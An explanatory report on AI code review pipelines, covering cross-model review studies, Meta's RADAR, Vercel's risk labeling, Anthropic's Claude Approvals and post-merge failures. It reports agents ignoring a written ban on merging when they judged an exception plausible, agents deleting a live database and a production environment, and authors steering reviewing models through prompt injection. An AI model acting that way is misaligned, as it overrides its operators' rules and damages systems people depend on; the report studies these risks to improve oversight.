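Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then plant five errors in each. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed this material in 900 sessions. The table shows the main comparison, in which every review took place in a fresh session and the reviewer saw only the work.

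| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Opus 4.6 | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Opus reviews did. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Opus reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly by being the better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test of whether using a different model helps. The mixed pair led by only 4 points in that comparison, which could be chance. One piece of work was left out of the comparison because a GPT-5.4 session failed. Song acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of a different model from that of a more capable one.

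The two models' misses were not independent either. Neither model found 65 of the 150 errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Together they found 57% of the errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found 64%. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two errors that the others had missed.

Song also warns about the quality of the data. The same-model reviews survive only as transcriptions, without the raw output. Song excluded one run of these reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. An automatic matcher, which nobody audited by hand, decided whether a comment described a planted error. It may have undercounted the errors Opus found, because it relied partly on Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English. Opus found 56,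 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the headline figures include the best run.

Only a third of the material was code, and the advantage of a second model is less apparent there. Song reports F1, which combines recall and precision. On code, Opus scored 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same information and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. On tutorials, every reviewer from another company did better than Opus. These differences are averages over ten items each, and Song did not test whether they could be due to chance.

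A different model can also make its own mistakes. By a rough keyword count, 136 false alarms came from reviewers that said a feature or tool did not exist, probably because it was missing from their training data. In an agent-only pipeline, a coding agent might respond to such a false alarm by removing code that works.

### A second model that makes the code worse

Review can do more damage when the reviewer also edits the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer could not run any code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

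| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

For Claude's programs, Codex, the reviewer from another company, was clearly worse than Claude itself. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the hidden tests. Codex fixed 30% of Claude's ten wrong programs and broke 12% of the 106 correct ones. These rates are rough because the numbers are small. At these rates, Codex's reviews would break more programs than they fixed for any writer that gets more than about 70% of its programs right, and Claude got 91% right.

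Claude's reviews of Codex look much more useful, but not necessarily because the two models differ. Claude solved more problems alone (106) than the two did together in either order, so it may simply have been solving the problems again when it reviewed Codex's code. One of the repairs also did not involve the program's logic and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the code.

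The setup probably exaggerates the harm. Most reviewing agents post comments instead of replacing the program, and a pipeline can rerun its tests after each edit. Those tests would catch some of the broken programs but would miss faults like the ones that only the hidden tests exposed here.

### Models that judge their own work

The case for a second model would be weaker if models could reliably find their own mistakes. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested this with 11 models that converted short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Some code behaves differently in the two versions. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so a function's behavior can change without the function being edited. In a separate call, each model then judged whether its converted function still behaved as before, without being told that it had written the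 function.

The models changed the behavior in 262 of 660 attempts on the 20 functions that contained traps of this kind. They endorsed 83 of those changes (31.7%). Six models endorsed none of their own changes, while one endorsed all 25. In one judgment, that model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, but then concluded that the behavior was the same because the new code used the same division sign.

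The 31.7% depends partly on a strict definition of a change. Returning 2.0 instead of 2 counted, and about a third of the changes were only differences of this sort, which would not affect some programs. The functions were also ten lines or shorter, and several of the models were small or old. But the gap between models is too large to dismiss, and it was not explained by how well they wrote code. The model that changed behavior most often, in 65% of attempts, endorsed none of its changes. A model that objected to everything would also endorse none, so this result alone does not make a model a good reviewer.

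Reddy and colleagues found that the models tended to fail on the same functions, with an average correlation of 0.52 between their failure rates. A second model could therefore plausibly miss the same mistakes as the first, though the study did not test whether one model would catch another's changes. The six models that endorsed none of their own changes do show that a model can recognize a mistake it has just made.

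Models can also prefer their own work to better work by people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found this in six recent models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The tasks were not code reviews, and the models may have been unable to tell what made the human work better, rather than biased toward their own. Either cause could lead an agent in a pipeline to keep its own patch when a person has offered a better one.

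Part of this preference may come from shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model to grade other models. The grader overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Hiding the author's name from a reviewing agent won't remove this bias, because it would arise even if the agent weren't told whose work it was reviewing.

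### Remedies for shared misses

A model that reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote it still has its earlier reasoning in its context. Starting a fresh session removes that reasoning and takes almost no extra effort, but the benefit may be small. In Song's experiment, Opus scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be chance. Asking for another review in the same conversation was significantly worse, at 21.7%. Reddy and colleagues used a separate call for every judgment, and the models still endorsed nearly a third of their own mistakes.

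The writer's reasoning can also reach a fresh session through the pull request description. A team could have one reviewer read the code before seeing the description, and another check the code against the request. At least one reviewer has to see the request to tell whether the change does what the company asked for.

Using a different model as the reviewer can help catch mistakes that come from one model's training. The experiments suggest that the reviewer should be at least as capable as the model that wrote the code, and that the two will share more mistakes than independent models would. Different models learn from much of the same public text, and some problems are hard for all of them, as parts of the missile program were for students at two universities. A team can measure the overlap on bugs from its own history by having both models review the changes that introduced them. If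 each model misses 30% of the bugs and both miss the same 20%, the second model catches only a third of the bugs the first one missed, even though it catches 70% of all the bugs.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not fix a misleading task description. Reviewer models from three companies could all misread the installment request as the coding agent did, and expect six payments instead of seven. Suppose that 20 of 100 faults come from descriptions that mislead every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the other 80. One reviewer would then miss 30 faults and two together would miss about 21, but adding more reviewers could never reduce the number below 20.

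Removing those 20 requires information from outside the description, such as a worked example from the company or an answer to a question. Knight and Leveson's students could email questions about the specification, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. An agent-only pipeline can work the same way if agents can ask questions of whoever requested the change.

Using different models as reviewers can help show when the company needs to clarify what it meant. If one review gives six as the correct number of payments and another gives seven, the pipeline can prompt the company to say which it intended. Agreement on six would not trigger that prompt.

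## How pipelines decide what may merge without a person

Adding reviewers never eliminates missed faults, so a team that merges changes without a person has to accept that some will be wrong. Whether it can afford this depends on the change. Suppose a human review costs the billing company $40 in working time, and the reviewer would catch a fault that the agents missed in 2% of changes. If a fault in the invoice template costs $300 to fix, the average review of a template change saves $6, which is less than the review costs. If a fault in the code that charges credit cards costs $50,000, the average review of a change to that code saves $1,000.

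In risk-based merging, low-risk changes merge after automatic checks, and people review the rest. A team can't know a change's true risk in advance, so it has to estimate the risk from signs such as which files the change touches, who or what wrote it, and how similar changes have turned out.

### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews code changes and merges some of them without a person. Meta built it because changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly through coding agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

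RADAR first sorts changes by their source. Some come from fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit throughout the codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. Once Meta has approved a script, its changes need no further model review. Others come from RACER, a tool in which an agent does a routine job, such as deleting unused code, by following a prewritten prompt called a runbook. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people rejected or reverted few of them, and enough of them were merged to judge its record. Each runbook also has a daily limit, between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta bars runbooks with words like "test" in their names, so that agents do not alter the testing system without human review.

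RADAR sends a change to a person, whatever its source, if it touches open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on public companies' financial reporting.

The next stage uses the Diff Risk Score, a machine learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta ranks changes by this score and sets a cutoff for each source of changes.

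| Source of the change | Model reviews each change | Risk score required |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed script | no | none |
| RACER runbook that Meta has cleared for a looser limit | yes | safest 50% of changes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | yes | safest 20% |
| Person | yes | safest 5%, by default |

The cutoff is strictest for people's changes, perhaps because a runbook repeats one narrow job with a known record, while a person might change anything. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one effectively skips the score for bots' changes and relies on the model review.

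In that review, a language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as added tests or the removal of dead code, and signs of risk, such as logic errors or security holes. The model can accept a change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when its confidence is 8, so the threshold is hard to interpret.

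RADAR also relies on deterministic checks such as CI, which don't depend on a model's judgment. Changes by bots then wait for a set time before they land, during which a person can reject them. This delay helps only if somebody looks at the change, which may be rare when RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day.

If a change written by a person passes, the author can land it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR waives this later review for changes that meet stricter criteria. Authors can always wait for a human review before landing a change.

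### One third of the reverts and one fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it landed had one third the revert rate of other changes at Meta and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These ratios do not measure the effect of removing human review, because Meta had picked out the changes that seemed safest.

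The risk score could produce a large gap in incident rates by itself. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes cause 60 and the other 9,000 cause 40. The incident rate is then 6% among the flagged changes and 0.44% among the rest, less than a thirteenth as high, even if people review both groups in the same way. RADAR's other filters probably widen the gap. For example, a runbook that causes an incident no longer qualifies, which removes the sources with the worst records. Selection may also explain why the gap is so much larger for incidents than for reverts, because the score mainly predicts incidents.

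The rates are per change reviewed, including 203,570 changes that RADAR did not land. People may have landed some of these, but any that their authors abandoned could not cause a revert or an incident. If authors abandoned all of them, and the comparison group contained only landed changes, RADAR's revert rate per landed change would be about half that of other changes, rather than a third.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts at Meta examined the production incidents and seem, from the wording, to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, human review would have done little to prevent incidents from these changes. But the experts were judging in hindsight, and the paper does not give the number of incidents.

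Meta also loosened one cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety. They don't report the approval rate under the old cutoff or the failure rate of the changes that only the looser cutoff let in. Those changes could have failed more often without much effect on the average failure rate across half a million changes.

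The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people take 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would make the reduction about 77%, or that they take 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. Either way, some of the difference would come from selection, because people can also deal with simple changes quickly.

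Researchers could directly test the effect of removing human review by sending a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and comparing the results with those of the other half.

### Vercel's experiment

The web hosting company Vercel came closer to such a test. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026, is about the repository for its website, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboard. People used to approve every change there, but more than half of the pull requests received no comments, and reviewers approved 18% in under five minutes.

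Vercel now has a Gemini model label each pull request as high or low risk. High risk includes changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure and anything that could corrupt data. Low risk includes styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off. The model has to quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, so that it judges the code and not just the title. Pull requests that change 100 or more files, or that touch code with a designated owner, always go to a person.

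Vercel tuned the model to err on the side of high risk, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review while a miss lets risky code through. The model labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high risk. The remaining 7% and 8% could merge without review unless another rule stops them.

Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions while the model's labels had no effect on merging. It then showed the labels to engineers, who could dispute them, and after that an agent began approving low-risk changes. The company had decided beforehand to stop if the repository's revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual level. That is a loose limit for changes that people seldom revert.

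| Low-risk pull requests | Number | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without human review | 671 | 0 |
| Reviewed by a person | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |

Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is accurate, but two reverts are too few to reveal much of a difference. Changes were also not randomly assigned to review. Engineers could still ask for one on a low-risk change, and 43% of low-risk changes were reviewed. If engineers asked more often when they had doubts, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with.

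The figures show how much sorting by risk matters. Before the experiment, the revert rate for the whole repository was 1.7%. Low-risk changes that people did review were reverted at less than a quarter of that rate. Comparing the 671 unreviewed changes with all the others, as in Meta's figures, would therefore have made skipping review look beneficial.

One change during the experiment, to how the site redirects visitors, caused an incident and a rollback to an earlier version of the site. The model had labeled the change high risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. The model identified a risky kind of change but did not find what was wrong with it, though Vercel's account is that the model caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. Sending a change to a person helps only if that person can find the fault.

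Vercel also reports that human reviews of risky changes improved. Reviewers started on large high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel attributes the improvement to the lighter workload, though labeling changes as risky could have had the same effect. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with almost no scrutiny fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

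### Anthropic's own rules and the ones it sells

At Anthropic, the Claude Code team uses a model to decide whether each change needs approval from zero, one or two people. According to Wang, the team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. Unresolved findings from the reviewing agents or a separate security review block the merge. paddo adds that changes to billing code, the automatic updater and CI files always need a person, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

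Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that the team took more than six months to reach the point where some changes could merge without human review. At first, people reviewed everything. They stopped reviewing particular files once automated review was catching "100% of the issues there", a figure that can only include issues somebody noticed. Code owners still review changes to the core of the product by hand. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for the reviewing agent, and later versions of the agent must not do worse on that set.

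Between June and September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that people had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The figures also combine changes that people approved with changes they never saw, so they don't give a separate revert rate for the second group.

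Anthropic has since begun selling a similar system. When it announced Code Review in March, it described approving a pull request as "still a human call". Claude Ship, which followed in November, includes an agent, Claude Approvals, that can approve pull requests. *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this agent the most delicate part of the product.

With Claude Approvals, a team writes its rules in a file in the repository. The billing company could let Claude approve changes to the invoice template and require two people for the code that charges credit cards. If a change touches both, the stricter rule applies. Rules can depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's answer to a question, such as how risky the change is. A team can first run the rules in "observe mode" to see what results they would give, much as Vercel did with its labels.

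Merge rules can be weaker than they look. Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, lists ways for a change to merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. The author can count as one of the required people, so the author alone may satisfy a rule that requires one person. Permission to approve does not start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Failing the Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the team has made the check a requirement on GitHub.

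*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) criticizes the more permissive of the starter policies in Anthropic's setup guide. Once Claude's review has passed, that policy requires only one person, and the change's author counts. Mawer applied it to a real repository and found that almost every change to CI, agents' instructions or outside software could merge with no person other than its author looking at it. Claude Approvals protects its own policy file, but not CLAUDE.md, the file that tells Claude how to work in the repository. Anthropic is more careful with its command for following up on pull requests, which, according to Osmani, does not commit pending changes to CLAUDE.md or the CI settings, so a person has to commit them.

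Mawer proposes letting a model's judgment add human reviewers but never remove them, because wrongly adding a reviewer wastes only a little time, while wrongly removing one may let a dangerous change go in unread. Under this rule, a team would have to decide in advance which files are safe enough to skip review, and a model could only make exceptions by requiring review. Vercel and Meta save more time by letting a model's judgment remove reviewers, although both have fixed rules that it cannot override.

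Fixed rules can also depend on who wrote the change. GreenLight, for example, limits automatic approval to changes by PyTorch's own maintainers. PyTorch is open source, and RADAR always sends open-source code to a person. A limit on authors matters more in an open-source project than inside a company because strangers can propose changes.

### Merging by default, and never merging

Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, went much further in a demonstration. In *We built a software factory in 10 days. Here's what we learned*, Malguitou and Bichard (2026) describe building a note-taking app called Memo with no production code written by people. One agent reviewed pull requests, fixed CI failures and merged the changes when they were ready. Another tried out the live app after each merge. In ten days the agents merged 375 pull requests, with a median of 4.9 minutes from opening to merging.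 About 87% of the merged work had no human involvement.

The people wrote descriptions of what they wanted, set up the agents and handled the problems that agents passed to them. The agents produced a working app after several hours of work on a detailed description. A five-line description of a database feature also led to a working feature, but with faults such as a date picker that did not fit on the screen. Malguitou and Bichard blame most of the bugs on what the descriptions left out.

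The demonstration shows that agents can run the whole process, but not that the process is safe for an established product. Memo was new, so a bad merge could do little harm, and Malguitou and Bichard don't report how often merges were reverted or caused incidents. The billing company would have less reason to accept a merge after five minutes, because its customers already depend on the program.

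Grazier, by contrast, lets no agent merge anything in Whelk. Agents broke the written ban on merging, but the server permission that replaced it was still working in mid-November. Another written rule in the same repository prohibited comments in the code, and seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new ones. Grazier found that agents followed written rules until they had a plausible reason to make an exception in the case at hand, and now has a machine enforce any rule that matters.

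The trial lasted only seven weeks in one repository, but its result is easy to explain. Instructions only influence what an agent tries to do, so it can still attempt a merge, which the server will refuse if the agent lacks permission. This works only if the server can tell agents from people. At Manji's start-up, agents approved changes through the technical lead's account, so a server set to block merges by agents would not have recognized them.

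Whelk's agents also can't start a release, mark their own tasks as done or resolve questions they have put to Grazier. They may not suggest ways to check less of their work, such as reviewing a sample or letting some changes merge on tests alone. This rules out the methods Meta and Vercel use. Grazier objects that a long review queue means somebody made the changes too large.

This makes Grazier, the only person on the project, the bottleneck. The repository gained about 22 commits a day, and Grazier works on one branch at a time and limits each to 1,500 hand-written lines. Grazier considers this the right limit for software that will hold people's private data. A company with hundreds of engineers would probably need to share the reading among many people. At Vercel, sharing it had already led to reviews in which people did little more than click to approve.

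### Text meant to sway the reviewer

The author of a change can try to influence the reviewing agent's verdict through the change's description or code comments, for example by addressing instructions to the model, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Approvals, as Mawer quotes it, warns that an author's text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so reduce the number of approvals a change needs.

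No known defense makes a model immune to attack. Vercel cites research by Carlini and others that got past 12 published defenses, with success rates between 71% and 100%. Vercel therefore restricts what a misled model can do. The model has no tools and can't run code or open files. It can only choose between two labels, one for approval and one for a warning. If it returns anything else, the change goes to a person. Vercel also removes invisible characters from the text before the model reads it, and tests the system against known attacks every time it deploys a new version.

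Vercel's claim that a successful attack would at worst let one low-risk change merge without review seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labeled low risk. The limit on the damage comes from rules that apply regardless of the model's answer. Vercel never automatically approves pull requests from first-time contributors, and it always sends code with a designated owner to that owner.

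Anthropic's documentation similarly recommends that teams require a person to approve changes to important files, under a rule that does not depend on a model's answer. Claude Approvals also reads its rules from the main version of the repository, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules for its own approval. The agent that follows up on comments also needs protection, because someone could use a comment to try to make it change the code. According to Osmani, Anthropic's command by default reads comments only from the user, people with permission to edit the repository and Anthropic's GitHub app.

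These limits are less useful against employees, because most such systems trust them. An employee's text can also mislead a model by accident. In Selenium, for example, every model approved the faulty condition that its author had described wrongly.

### Who answers for the change

Companies also require approvals so that no employee can quietly make a harmful change alone. Auditors call this separation of duties. At the billing company, requiring a colleague's approval would make it much harder for an employee to redirect customers' payments to a private account. Two agents do not provide the same protection if one employee controls both, because the employee could have one write the change and the other approve it.

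Employees could use automation to get around human review before there were coding agents. GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets administrators stop its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving pull requests, because an employee could use the service to supply the approval that was supposed to come from a colleague. To avoid breaking existing systems, GitHub allowed these approvals by default. A team that adds a reviewing agent has to check for the same loophole.

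Audit rules do not necessarily require a human reviewer for every change. Vercel worked with its head of governance, risk and compliance, and reports that it remained compliant with SOC 2, a common audit standard for companies that handle customers' data. It argues that the standard requires a company to authorize, document, test and approve changes through a consistent process, but doesn't specifically require one engineer to read another's code. Previously, 52% of approvals had no explanation. Now every pull request has a record of its risk label and the reasons for it.

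Such a record lets people see later why a change was merged. It is weaker evidence that the decision was right, because a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong label. Vercel's argument may also not apply to every kind of software. Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from RADAR, which suggests that it did not want to rely on a model's approval for code that affects financial reporting.

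A model also cannot pay compensation or lose its job. If a faulty installment plan overcharges customers, they will complain to the billing company, and replying that an agent approved the code will not help the company much. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defects even when they were not negligent. Depending on its contract with the agent's vendor, a company may be able to recover some of its losses, but it still has to deal with its own customers.

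Inside the company, somebody has to be responsible for each change before it goes wrong. The Claude Code team's principle is "You land it, you own it", according to Wang. The owner is clear when an engineer asks for a change and merges it, but less clear when an agent starts the work. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that works in the chat program Slack, can watch a channel for bug reports and open a pull request for each one. In July it was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, Wu told Willison. A team that works this way needs a rule for who owns a change that no person asked for.

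The owner also has to be available. Meta requires authors who use RADAR to belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. After Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, the busiest time for merges moved from 2–4 p.m. to 6–10 p.m. If a change breaks something in the evening, fewer colleagues may be around to help.

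## What shows up only after the merge

Once a merged change is live, customers use it in ways that no test author imagined. Someone pays in a currency that has no cents, or presses a button twice because the page is slow. What happens in production, the running system that customers depend on, is evidence about the change that is independent of the coding agent's description and choice of tests. But customers run into the faults, so teams try to expose only a few customers to the change at first.

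### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. Suppose the billing company handles 200,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version. By noon the new version has handled 1,000 requests and failed on 20. Over the same hours, the old version failed on two in every 1,000. A monitoring program detects the difference and sends all the traffic back to the old version, which is called an automatic rollback. If the new version had done as well as the old one, the program would have sent it 10% of the traffic, then 50%, then all of it. The comparison has to cover the same hours because failures also rise for other reasons, such as trouble at a bank.

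A rollback changes which version is running but leaves the faulty change in the repository. Unless someone reverts that change, the next release will bring the fault back.

The Claude Code team uses several such stages, according to Wang. A new feature starts behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release, and Anthropic's employees use it first. It then goes to users on the "latest" channel, and later to those on the "stable" channel. Its author and the engineers on call watch for trouble, and can turn off the flag or revert a broken build. Adam Wolff, who works on Claude Code, argues in *Engineering at AI Speed* that it is vital at this pace to use features internally and to quickly remove, or "unship", those that don't work out.

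An agent can also start on the repair. It reads the error messages in the logs (the program's record of what it did), looks through recent merges for a likely cause, writes a test that reproduces the failure, and opens a pull request. Finding the cause can be hard because many changes may have landed shortly before the failure. In Anthropic's main repository, which doesn't include Claude Code, the number of changes landing each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

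The test in such a repair is better evidence than most tests agents write, because its input came from a real user. But the agent may stop the alarm without fixing the fault. If the program crashes while sending a refund, the agent could make the program ignore the error. The failure rate would return to normal, but the customer would still have no refund.

### A fault in one request out of 100,000

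Staged releases are good at catching faults that affect many users. Suppose instead that a change makes the program fail on one request in 100,000. The chance that *n* requests include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Requests to the new version | Chance of at least one failure | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 5 days | about 1 hour |
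| 100,000 | 63% | 50 days | half a day |
| 300,000 | 95% | 150 days | a day and a half |

Few teams would keep a change at 1% of traffic for 150 days, so this fault will almost certainly reach full release, where it will affect about two requests a day.

Even 300,000 requests may not be enough to raise an alarm. The old version already fails on 0.2% of requests, so 300,000 requests produce about 600 ordinary failures, give or take about 25, and the new fault adds only three. Its extra failures would not reach twice the random variation until about 80 million requests, more than a year of the company's traffic. A monitoring program that groups failures by error message can detect the fault much sooner, because a new message stands out the first time it appears.

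The calculation also assumes that every request has the same chance of triggering the fault. The invoice date bug breaks this assumption. If the company had released the code in June, every invoice would have carried the right date until the last days of December, no matter how many the program printed.

A bug at Microsoft stayed hidden in a similar way. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365, its office software. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before Outlook and Teams went down in November. A trial with 1% of traffic might never produce the load that triggers such a bug. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

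### Wrong results that raise no alarm

Monitoring needs an oracle, just as a test does. It can easily detect a crash, an error code or a slow response, but usually not a wrong answer. When the installment function charges 200 a month instead of 171.43, the server records a successful request.

paddo lists several faults of this kind that Claude had passed in review and a model from another company then caught. One counted a refund twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe. Another let one user read another user's files by disguising the slashes in a file path. A third let a release go ahead with outdated passwords and keys when the source of the new ones was empty. If these faults had gone live, the failure rate might not have moved at all. A security hole can look like normal use even while someone is exploiting it.

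Corrupted records get harder to repair the longer they go unnoticed. At a company that sends 5,000 invoices a day, a fault that puts a wrong balance on one in 1,000 will produce 150 wrong invoices in a month. By then the wrong balances will also be in the backups, the payment reminders and perhaps a tax return.

A team can catch some of these faults by checking live data against rules. The billing company could check real customers' plans against its installment rule every night. It could also compare its refunds with the payment company's records, which would expose a refund that the program had counted twice. Neither check would catch the misread number of payments. The company depends on complaints to find that error, and a customer who doesn't know what the plan should cost may never complain.

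### What revert rates leave out

Teams revert only some of their bad merges. Suppose 40 of 1,000 merges are faulty. The team reverts 10, repairs 14 with new changes, disables 6 with feature flags, and hasn't noticed the other 10. The revert rate is 1%, although 4% of the merges were faulty. The revert rate can also be too high, because a team in a hurry may revert several harmless changes along with the faulty one.

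Coding agents may widen the gap by making quick repairs easier. If the team in the example starts to repair 19 faulty merges with new changes and reverts only five, its revert rate halves with no improvement in the code it merges. This could explain part of the 40% fall in the share of Claude Code's pull requests that people reverted, though better checks could explain it too. The same caution applies to the low revert rates at Meta and Vercel. The Claude Code team also tracks incidents, which would include some of the faults it repaired without a revert, but neither figure includes faults that nobody has noticed.

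### Harm that a rollback does not undo

A rollback restores the old code but leaves the data as the new code wrote it. Suppose the billing company starts storing amounts in whole cents, so that an installment of 33.33 becomes 3333. If an unrelated fault forces a rollback a day later, the old version reads that record as 3,333.00. Careful teams avoid this by releasing a version that can read both forms before releasing one that writes the new form.

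Some harm happens outside the program, where withdrawing a release can't undo it. On 31 March 2026, a release of Claude Code included a file that exposed the product's entire source code, 512,664 lines in 2,203 files. People had copied it across the internet within hours, according to Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI*. Anthropic could withdraw the release, but not the copies. Similarly, the billing company can't take back an email that shows one customer how much another owes.

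*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code plan and carry out changes to a website's servers. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live system as a duplicate that was safe to delete, and it erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that letting the agent make the changes from start to finish had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

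Staged releases at least limit how many people this kind of harm affects. A faulty version that emails the wrong customers does much less damage at 1% of traffic than at 100%.

### Outages at Amazon

Journalists and companies have often disagreed about whether AI caused a particular outage. The best-known disputes concern Amazon.

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed employees, blamed Amazon's coding agent Kiro. According to The Verge's summary of that report, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and the service was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it can push changes, but it had its operator's permissions,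 which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the outage extremely limited, said no customers had asked about it, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both accounts.

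In both accounts, someone or something had more access than intended. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, both explanations can be true, because the agent made a destructive choice and the permissions allowed it. As with Grazier's ban on merging, a rule that agents need approval works only if the permissions enforce it.

The second dispute is about Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The *Financial Times* saw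 two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Last Week in AWS, a publication about Amazon's cloud business, mocks the distinction between AI advice and AI-written code. The distinction makes little difference to shoppers, but it matters for judging agent-only pipelines because here a person decided to act on the advice.

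Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* gives a more damaging account of an incident on 2 March, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times. The incident led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. This may be the incident that Amazon acknowledged. The wrong delivery times are also an example of a plausible wrong result, though the website errors and lost orders could both have alerted Amazon to the problem.

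According to NDTV, Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" of 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before release. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both can be true if the reset applies to every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it.

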